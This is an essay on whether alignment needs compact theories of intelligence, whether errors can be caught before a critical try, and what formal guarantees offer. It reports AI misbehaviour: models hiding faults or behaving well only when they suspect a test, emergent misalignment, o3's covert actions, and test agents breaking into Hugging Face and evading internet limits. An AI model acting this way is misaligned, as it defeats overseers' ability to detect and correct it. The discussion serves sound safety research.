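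Realists can point to a case where a method that looked scruffy turned out to be neat. In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky (2008) showed that one simple neural network can be exactly equivalent to a standard Bayesian method. He also mocked the habit of calling neural networks things like "scruffy" and "emergent" and boasting that nobody knows how they work.

Naive Bayes sorts things into classes and assumes that their features are independent once the class is known. The simple Bayesian version of Pathfinder made the same assumption. In Yudkowsky's example, Nude Nellie never wears clothes, but once we know she is human, this doesn't make her any less likely to speak.

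Suppose that a thing is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and that each of two features appears in 90% of A and 10% of B. Each feature is then nine times likelier under A. If both are present, Bayes's rule gives:

```
odds of A to B    =  1 × 9 × 9  =  81 to 1
probability of A  =  81/82  ≈  0.988
```

A network can do the same calculation with a single unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through the S-shaped logistic curve, the same curve that turns reward scores into predicted preferences in RLHF. The right weight for each feature is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which here is ln 9, or about 2.2:

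```
total   =  ln 9 + ln 9  =  ln 81  ≈  4.39
output  =  1 / (1 + e^−total)  =  1 / (1 + 1/81)  =  81/82  ≈  0.988
```

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the two answers must agree. If a present feature counts as +1 and an absent one as −1, the unit also handles absences correctly. With one feature present and the other absent, the total is zero and the output is 50%.

Yudkowsky guessed that logistic units often work well because they let in "a little Bayesian reasoning while the designers aren't looking". He predicted that any such method that worked would turn out to have Bayesian structure, and that Bayesians would then explain its assumptions, its failures and the meaning of its learned weights.

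A network with three layers would not, in general, amount to three layers of naive Bayes, a possibility one reader raised immediately. The single unit computes Bayes's rule because someone chose the classes and the features, and because the features are independent within each class. If the second feature repeated the first, the unit would count the same evidence twice, as MYCIN's rule could. In a large network, most units receive their inputs from other units, and nobody has assigned them a class to recognise, so there is no obvious likelihood ratio for a weight to match. Many modern networks also use other curves in their inner layers, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

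A language model's outputs are still probabilities, and training pushes them towards the predictions a Bayesian with the right assumptions would make. But this describes what the network achieves as a whole, and doesn't give the individual weights the readable meanings that Yudkowsky predicted.

### Building a mind and understanding one

Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks in the same period. He wrote that an artificial network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and he saw no reason why intelligence should emerge from one. After deep learning succeeded, one reader of these remarks said he had simply been wrong. Another pointed out that he had praised a robot that ran on a network of about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its builders knew how it worked. This reader took Yudkowsky to be objecting to networks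 that nobody understood. The reader still accepted that deep learning's success counted against Yudkowsky's judgement of what would work, though not necessarily of what people could align.

Deep learning developers did not need a theory of reasoning, but that doesn't show that none exists. Evolution produced human brains without a theory, and this doesn't prove that brains have no principles. The failure of hand-written rules is also inconclusive, because researchers may have written down the wrong rules, as the Yale shooting problem showed they sometimes did.

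Since the rise of deep learning, realists have had to hope that a trained network contains a theory of intelligence much shorter than a list of its parameters.

A participant in the discussion of Altair's essay offered some evidence that intelligence has a compact theory. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every program that would reproduce the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out in full, but he reported that language models apparently came fairly close on suitable test sequences without special training.

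He called the connection very loose. The result suggests that the ideal is a sensible standard, because a system comes close to it without being designed to, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. Two chess programs can choose the same moves after different calculations, and a language model could likewise approach ideal predictions with thousands of kludges.

### Regularities inside networks

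Direct evidence comes from looking inside networks, and some of it favours the realists. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where the count starts again after 112. Its weights looked like noise. They found that the network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as:

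```
cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b
```

Nobody had given it these formulas. The mess had hidden a short algorithm, as MIRI's intuition would suggest.

The way a large language model does addition looks more like Minsky's picture of the brain. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when a Claude model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

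A much broader regularity appeared in July 2026, when *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with global workspace theory, which describes the human brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it deliberately.

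Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for internal activity that the model was ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in activity would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

```
J            =  average of (change in final activity / change in activity at this layer)
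word scores  =  U × J × (activity at this layer)
```

U is the table of numbers that the model already uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. The averaging separates the words the model is generally disposed to output from effects specific to one text. The highest-scoring words form a short list that describes what the layer is doing. Gurnee and colleagues used the name "J-space" for the activity that a few such words can describe.

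The researchers then found that the J-space did more than prepare words for output. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared there. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named the franc, instead of the peseta, as the country's currency before the euro. But it could still continue the passage in good Spanish. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the J-space altogether, the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

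No one had designed or trained the model to have a workspace. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer, so it is also a small, orderly part of a large, disorderly whole. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, infers that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reasoning. A realist can cite the orderly workspace as support, although the duplicate routes fit Minsky's view.

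Anthropic also published invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, welcome the result but list several differences from the brain. Information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely, but the experiments have only partly shown this in Claude. The brain keeps information there by passing signals back and forth, which the model does little of. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of the 25 overlap and later analysis suggested about six distinct ideas. Nanda's comment includes a replication of some of the findings on a model anyone can download.

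Erik Hoel, who writes about consciousness, is more hostile, arguing in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) makes the same distinction. Hoel's objection is weaker against the claim about structure, because the experiment with Spanish and French could easily have failed. But the method detects only structure that corresponds to words, mostly single words, so it would miss any equally important structure that does not.

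If brains and language models develop similar workspaces despite their very different machinery, it may be because any system that reasons flexibly needs one. That would be a principle of intelligence. But language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the organisation of human thought along with its contents. The two cases are not independent, and the paper cannot distinguish between these explanations.

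### What would settle the question

The best evidence for a compact theory would be a few principles that correctly predict, without being adjusted for each case, what researchers will find inside several networks. The networks should differ in design, developer and training data, and at least one should have learned without any human text. For a workspace, the principles would have to predict how much it holds and which abilities the network loses when researchers block it. The J-space doesn't meet this standard, because Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the idea from neuroscience and measured its size after finding it.

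Failure to find a compact theory of intelligence isn't enough to show that none exists, since people may just not have looked hard enough. To test this, researchers could take systems of increasing ability and write the shortest account of each that predicts its behaviour in new situations. If the accounts kept getting longer as the systems improved, and equally capable systems needed quite different ones, intelligence would be more like matrix multiplication, where the methods have become ever more complicated. Nobody can carry out this test yet, because researchers have complete accounts only of very small networks.

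For alignment, a theory would also have to predict what a system tries to do. It could correctly predict how well an AI reasons without predicting whether the AI would hide a fault from its developers.

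## Whether errors can be found and corrected in time

When the Yale group showed SAM in 1975, a wrong answer could have spoiled the demonstration. If the program had said that John ate the menu, everyone in the room would have noticed, and Wendy Lehnert could have changed a rule and tried again. Neat and scruffy AI both owe their successes to decades of this kind of trial and error.

The precedent is most likely to mislead on this point. A misaligned AI may look successful, because a system with its own goals can have a reason to show its developers what they hope to see. If it is capable enough, people may be unable to undo its first open failure. Some errors in the neat–scruffy dispute were also hard to see. MYCIN could count the same evidence twice, and years passed before David Heckerman worked out exactly what its rule for combining evidence assumed. But specialists could judge the treatments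 MYCIN recommended, and nobody had to worry that the program was hiding something.

### The first critical try

The best-known statement of the problem is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so intelligent that a misaligned one would kill everybody. He accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that nobody would survive a failure on that try to learn from it.

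Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the problem is impossible. He thinks people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. If a textbook from a century ahead fell into their hands, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the book would contain the simple ideas that work reliably. Researchers tend to find such ideas late. His example is the S-shaped logistic curve, which most neural networks used for decades before researchers adopted a simpler rule called ReLU. If *x* is a unit's total input, the two rules are:

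```
S-shaped curve:  output = 1 / (1 + e^−x)           slope is never above 1/4
ReLU:            output = x if x > 0, otherwise 0   slope is 1 when x > 0
```

Training sends corrections backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies them by the slope of its activation function. If we ignore the weights, ten layers of S-shaped functions shrink a correction to less than a millionth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. The ReLU function passes the correction on at full strength wherever its input is positive. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first critical try with alignment's equivalent of the S-shaped function.

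He would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for a proof of safety. In an essay from the same year, Soares calls it "silly" to seek provable safety guarantees for such systems. Both want good reason to believe that a method will work in conditions where nobody has tried it.

*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons why errors might not be found and corrected in time. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it where they would be fatal, so its good behaviour has to carry over to very different conditions. Some problems may appear only at higher levels of capability, or return after a patch has suppressed them. Researchers could try to produce these problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only to the extent that they predict all the dangerous ones, manage to produce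 them, and find solutions that also work on the more capable AI.

One alignment problem is that an AI may change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky supposes, for lack of better information, that this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem. If so, around half of the others would first appear later, in systems that might already be able to hide them.

Soares illustrates this with an analogy in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Suppose people want to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator, so they first make him mock dictator of their town. He behaves well, but his neighbours can still beat him up, and he has no army to intimidate parliament. A good theory of Bob's mind might predict what he would do with real power, but the theory wouldn't face a real test until he had that power.

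Soares therefore expects theories to fail on the first critical try as well. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for almost everything people could measure, yet if they had used it to aim a payload at a distant planet at close to the speed of light, the payload would have missed. There were only slight signs of the error, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

### The sharp left turn

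In his 2022 essay, Soares describes a possible "sharp left turn", in which an AI's good behaviour suddenly stops carrying over to new situations while its abilities still do. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games. The company teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game and not to strip-mine the landscape, and finds that it answers moral questions well. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master fields such as physics and psychology without specific training, but its willingness to be shut down does not carry over to the new situations.

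He argues that many kinds of training teach an AI to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful for almost anything, but that no comparable force pulls its goals towards the ones its developers want. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and so gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

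The comparison shows that a selection process can produce a mind with goals other than the one it selects for. It is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen when people design the process, watch for the problem and change the training in response.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that AIs might take power abruptly and that there will be a first critical try, but he rejects the idea that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between these last two claims. *AGI Ruin* allows for learning from weaker systems, so the two men seem to disagree mainly about how useful that learning will be.

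Christiano expects AI to improve gradually. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that hides its abilities. Before anyone has an AI that can design dangerous nanotechnology, there should be one that does something slightly less impressive. Developers would keep training as intelligence increased, so they would never have to take a method that worked on weak AI and apply it directly to overwhelmingly powerful AI.

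Suppose, for illustration, that ten equal steps separate present AI from the dangerous level, and that an alignment method has a 95% chance of continuing to work at each step.

| What researchers do | Chance that the method works at the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| Make all ten steps at once | 0.95^10 ≈ 60% |
| Find and repair any failure after each of the first nine steps | 95% |
| Do the same, but half of the failures stay hidden | 0.975^9 × 0.95 ≈ 76% |

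Christiano concedes that, even in the best case, nobody can test the last step in advance. Gradual progress makes that step much smaller, but it helps much less if failures stay hidden or if the next step comes before researchers finish fixing them.

Christiano also considers evolution a weak analogy. He prefers animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability, though breeding might fail far beyond that range. Others go further and argue that alignment will generalise better than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews that argument and suggests that the two sides differ partly in how much human supervision they assume.

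Christiano, a leading defender of experiments, is more worried about whether people will act on what they learn. Researchers often settle arguments about method by seeing what fails. But companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failure may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He concedes a good part of the case for theory, because he thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions.

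### Gradual progress that stops being gradual

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces much of the dispute to how fast each man expects AI to improve. The reviewer divides the field into "Prosers", who expect smooth progress and value experiments, and "Poets", who expect jumps and value theory. The reviewer, a Poet, argues that AI progress could be smooth for years and then speed up greatly without any sudden jump in ability.

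In this picture, ordinary AI tools speed up AI research a little, while a design made specifically for self-improvement starts out worse but grows faster. Each follows a curve that rises without limit at some date, and actual progress follows whichever curve is higher. With invented numbers, where *t* is time in years:

```
ordinary tools:    10 / (20 − t)     without limit at year 20
special design:     1 / (11 − t)     without limit at year 11

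at year 10:   both curves reach 1
              the first is rising by 0.1 a year, the second by 1 a year
```

Up to year 10, people would see only the gentler curve. Progress would then become ten times as fast, and the date at which it becomes unlimited would be one year away instead of ten. No real technology improves without limit, but the example shows that a record of smooth progress doesn't guarantee time to correct errors later. It doesn't show that a second curve exists, and the reviewer's reasons for expecting one are theoretical.

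The reviewer also values experiments, but mainly when there is a solid theory for interpreting them and extending their results. A commenter on the review, evidently Yudkowsky, objects to being called a Poet. He denies that anyone can solve these problems on paper, and wants humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence before going on.

When McCarthy doubted that networks could learn abstractions, he had a neat programme to offer instead. The alignment dispute differs greatly because, if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, his argument counts against relying on experiments but does little to support relying on theory.

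### Whether findings transfer

Christiano's hopes depend on whether trials give feedback in time to help and on how well findings about present models transfer to more capable ones. People often confuse these two conditions, but a researcher might have excellent tests for a small model and learn nothing from them about a large one.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called "emergent misalignment" after further training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. Nobody in the examples had asked for the holes, and the assistant didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked about things unrelated to programming.

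The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and about 6% of the time on 48 questions they chose in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the controls, in which neither models trained on secure code nor models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching showed the effect. The code itself therefore seemed to matter less than what it implied about an assistant that would write it for an unsuspecting user.

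The experiment was cheap, safe and repeatable, so there was plenty of feedback. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide some evidence on transfer by repeating it on GPT-4o and on twelve downloadable models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each downloadable model on secure code and another on insecure code, had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and used another AI to score the results. One sentence asked what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The version of the largest model trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

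GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the twelve other models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one run out of two. An experimenter who had tried insecure code only on smaller models would have had little reason to worry about larger ones. With so few large models tested, the size threshold is uncertain, and it may not apply to other kinds of training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a 32-billion-parameter model became misaligned at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

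They also found a simple remedy, stopping training sooner. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. But on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of one large model behaved much like the fully trained one.

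### Remedies that only appear to work

There are other remedies, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have found several ways to realign such a model quickly. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that some popular remedies hide the problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions from the original experiment, both normally and with an instruction to put the answer inside a template that looked like code.

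| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, asked normally | Misaligned answers, with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked the questions only in the normal way would have thought the mixture nearly harmless. Training the model on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem either. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

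A later study also corrected the 2025 study. The model trained on insecure code meant for teaching had seemed safe, but GPT-4.1 with the same kind of training became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. Betley took part in both studies, so this is a good example of experimenters finding their own mistake. The correction took about fourteen months, however, and AI companies now replace their leading models faster than that.

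Steven Byrnes has a different worry about transfer. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that the good behaviour of today's language models is real evidence about those models. He thinks they behave well because they first learn to continue human writing, and so pick up human habits of politeness and honesty along with human skills. Later training mostly selects among those habits.

Byrnes illustrates the role of imitation with a hypothetical example, in which a model tries to write a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might have a 10^−50 chance of writing it correctly. Learning from human text might raise the chance to 0.1%, and all later training to 30%, so imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 powers of ten. He expects future AIs to get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, including manipulation. Their developers would then have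 lost imitation as the source of good behaviour. If he is right, even a complete understanding of today's models might not apply to later ones, because they would be a different kind of system. But nobody has built the design he predicts, and Christiano thought it overconfident to expect AI to change that much.

### Models that recognise a test

Experiments also become less informative when a model can tell that it is in one, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They often measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

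A rise of this size can look like progress in alignment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it goes from suspecting a test in 2% of cases to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to about 7.9%, although the model would behave just as badly in real use.

There is some evidence that this happens. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, trained the o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed those mentions. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests.

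The researchers could discover this only because the model wrote down its suspicions. A model that did not write them down would be closer to Bob, the mock dictator who knows his neighbours are watching. Christiano can still reply that researchers found the problem early, in models that posed no threat of taking over, and have begun to study it.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

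The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them and later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

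The July attack happened during a test. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people can at least make their early mistakes in safe conditions, but a sufficiently capable system can make the test itself dangerous. The attack also supports Christiano's position, because it was a serious failure that people noticed, survived and could investigate. However, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source, which is less reassuring.

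A second case went better. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted on this warning despite the commercial cost, which is evidence against the fear that companies will ignore such warnings as long as their products are valuable.

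The decision to withhold the model is only one case, and it concerned a fault that the tests could detect. A model that behaved well only during tests would have passed. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't prevent accidents during training and testing, which is when the July and September incidents happened.

### Which research people can check

Soares worries that officials will be unable to tell real solutions from fake ones when one company points out how rarely its AI says bad words and another says its tests show that its AI cannot yet deceive people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a useful way to sort such claims in a 2025 essay on whether AIs could safely take over alignment research. He asks how anyone would know whether a piece of research was good.

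Some research tries to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Most experimental alignment work has no single number to improve, but people can repeat experiments, compare explanations and test new predictions, as in ordinary science. Mathematicians can check proofs. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging all three kinds of work. He is less confident about "conceptual" research, where people can only think and argue, and never see the answer. His examples include theories of agency, descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, and overall arguments that a system is safe.

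The division between claims that people can check and claims that they can't differs from the one between neats and scruffies. People can check both a neat's theorem and a scruffy's experiment, although a proof cannot show that its assumptions fit the world. They cannot check informal arguments in either way, and these include much of the reasoning behind agent foundations, the sharp left turn and Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. What people can check also changes over time. Carlsmith notes that ideas about AI deception were once purely theoretical, and that researchers can now test some of them on real models.

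Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check. AIs as good as the best human experts could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of supervising and understanding AIs. People could then use the best methods to judge AI work that they can't check directly. They would have to infer, from an AI's honest work on checkable problems, that its work on the others was honest too. Carlsmith treats this as a question about how an AI's behaviour generalises, which is again the problem of transfer. The problem is worse if the AI is scheming, since it could do good work wherever people can check and sabotage the rest.

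In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of this kind of automation, in which AIs working as researchers mitigated ten target failures and Anthropic compared them with 28 humans. The task belonged to the part of alignment that Carlsmith considers easiest to check, because someone had already identified the failures and could measure whether they had become less common. The study is good evidence that AIs can help repair known faults, but much weaker evidence that they could find a fault nobody had thought of, or that anyone could judge their advice on whether a much more capable AI was safe.

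One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought he had separated the two kinds of research too sharply. Experimenters often fail to measure what they intend to, and it takes conceptual work to notice. In the 2025 study of insecure code, for example, the model trained on code for teaching passed every question, and the mistake was to assume that those questions would reveal any misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues suspected this and could confirm it with an experiment, but nobody can yet do that for claims about superintelligence.

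### What each side should expect to see

If Christiano is right, dangerous failures should keep appearing first in weaker and less harmful forms, and a remedy that works on one generation of models should need only modest changes for the next. Researchers should also find hidden failures faster than developers build new generations. The study of insecure code took fourteen months to correct, which counts against this last prediction, though a small academic group's pace may not show how fast a large company could work.

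Soares predicts that AIs will improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and he named some of these improvements in advance so that nobody would later cite them against him. He could imagine changing his mind if people came to understand intelligence, or if AIs passed certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he couldn't say which levels. He admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. In a comment on Arbital, a website that hosted essays on alignment, Yudkowsky similarly told Christiano that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the critical stage.

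Researchers could partly test this by taking a remedy developed on older models, applying it unchanged to each new generation, and looking for hidden failures with cues they had not used before. Christiano's view suggests that the remedy would become slightly less effective each time. Soares would expect it to hold up for a while and then collapse. On Byrnes's view, it should work less well on models that owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning, even if they are no more capable than the others. A few good generations would not rule out a later collapse, but a steep decline would be a strong warning that experiments on present models do not transfer to later ones.

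Theorists could also make predictions. In its 2015 work on the shutdown button, MIRI predicted how an agent's behaviour would change with the reward for shutting down. Experimenters could vary that reward for a trained model and see whether it hides faults or causes alarm as predicted. If the predictions held, Dewey would have the example of a useful theory that he asked for in 2017.

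## When a formal guarantee is worth its cost

If people may not notice an error in time to correct it, they have a reason to prove in advance that it can't happen. Engineers already do this for some software, at great expense. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing it for AI. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, whose textbook recorded the "victory of the neats", and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The proposal allows neural networks but calls for proofs about what they can do to the world.

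### The three parts of a guarantee

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), a guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. This evidence may be a proof that covers every case, or only an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

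Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot that must not hit the walls. In the world model, the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and loses at least 2 metres per second of speed for every second it brakes. At full speed it needs this much room to stop:

```
stopping distance  =  speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)
                   =  2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 2)  =  1.2 metres
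```

A small checking program sits between the network and the motors. It passes on a command only if the robot would still have room to stop afterwards, and otherwise it applies the brakes. The robot starts with enough room to stop, and every command the checker allows leaves it with enough, so it never hits a wall, whatever the network outputs. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to understand the network.

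Each of the three parts can fail. If someone spills water and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The proof is still valid, like the deduction in the Yale shooting problem, but the world model is wrong. The specification covers only walls, so the robot may drive off a loading dock. The checker may contain a bug. If it reads a distance of 4 feet as 4 metres, it will allow commands it should block.

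People are harder to model than floors, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to check all of it, rather than predicting what the person will do. Suppose anyone in the warehouse may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, and in that time a person could walk 2.2 metres towards it. Adding the 1.2 metres the robot travels while stopping, it needs a gap of 3.4 metres to be sure of stopping before they meet. This method doesn't require a model of human psychology, but in a busy warehouse the robot would hardly move, and the guarantee would not cover anyone who ran.

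A guarantee can also allow for doubts about the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it stays right for 10,000 steps is about 90%. Raising that to 99% requires making the chance of error at each step ten times smaller. Long-term guarantees therefore need extremely accurate models, even when the proof has no mistakes.

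Dalrymple and colleagues rank both world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. A handwritten rule about walls is at level 3. They regard such rules as routine for drones and medical devices, but nobody has an equally precise rule to stop a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

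### What testing cannot show

One reason to take on these difficulties is that testing can miss flaws. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Even without hostile users, testing is a slow way to rule out rare failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

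```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
p  ≈  −ln(0.05) / n  ≈  3 / n
```

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million trials with no failures. If she sees one failure, she needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without anyone having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The record is fairly weak evidence for this, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of the same record.

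Three million trials are hard to run with a car but easy to run with a small language model. The Alignment Research Center ran more than a thousand times as many in its experiments on rare outputs. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is often harder than running enough of them. Three million rewordings of one question may amount to only a few independent trials. Real use can also change, since other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The assumption that trials resemble real use fails altogether if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Attackers also won't choose inputs at random, so random trials don't represent their attacks.

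Knowing how a system is built can reduce the number of trials needed to establish how often it fails. Suppose two detectors look for dangerous requests, and about 3,000 trials of each show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same request less than once in a million. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take about three million trials instead of six thousand. But two detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same requests. MYCIN's rule for combining evidence relied on a similar assumption of independence.

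### The record of verified software

Software is the best place to look for evidence about the value of formal proof, because programmers have proved some programs correct and tested similar ones. One of the best-known cases is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's code did what its specification required.

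The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including nine spent on reusable methods and tools. If the effort grew only in proportion to size, the proof for a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

When Klein and colleagues compared the C code with a detailed version of the design, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also come up in testing, early use or automatic analysis. They had to assume that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking its output.

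In a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams of hackers attacked vehicles that used verified software. Nora Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme she directs, that verified components such as seL4 withstood these attacks, even on a helicopter. She also acknowledges that the effort needed to prove software correct has scaled poorly as systems grow.

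Comparing compilers gives better evidence of what proof adds, because the same test can be used on all of them. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

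Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs and found some in every compiler they tested. These included CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had built with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding a wrong translation in the verified part. The bugs they found were outside that part. For example, CompCert's description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert produced instructions that the assembler rejected.

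CompCert was also simpler than its main rivals, and simpler compilers may have fewer bugs. But the same team wrote the parts with bugs and the parts without, so the proof probably accounts for much of the difference.

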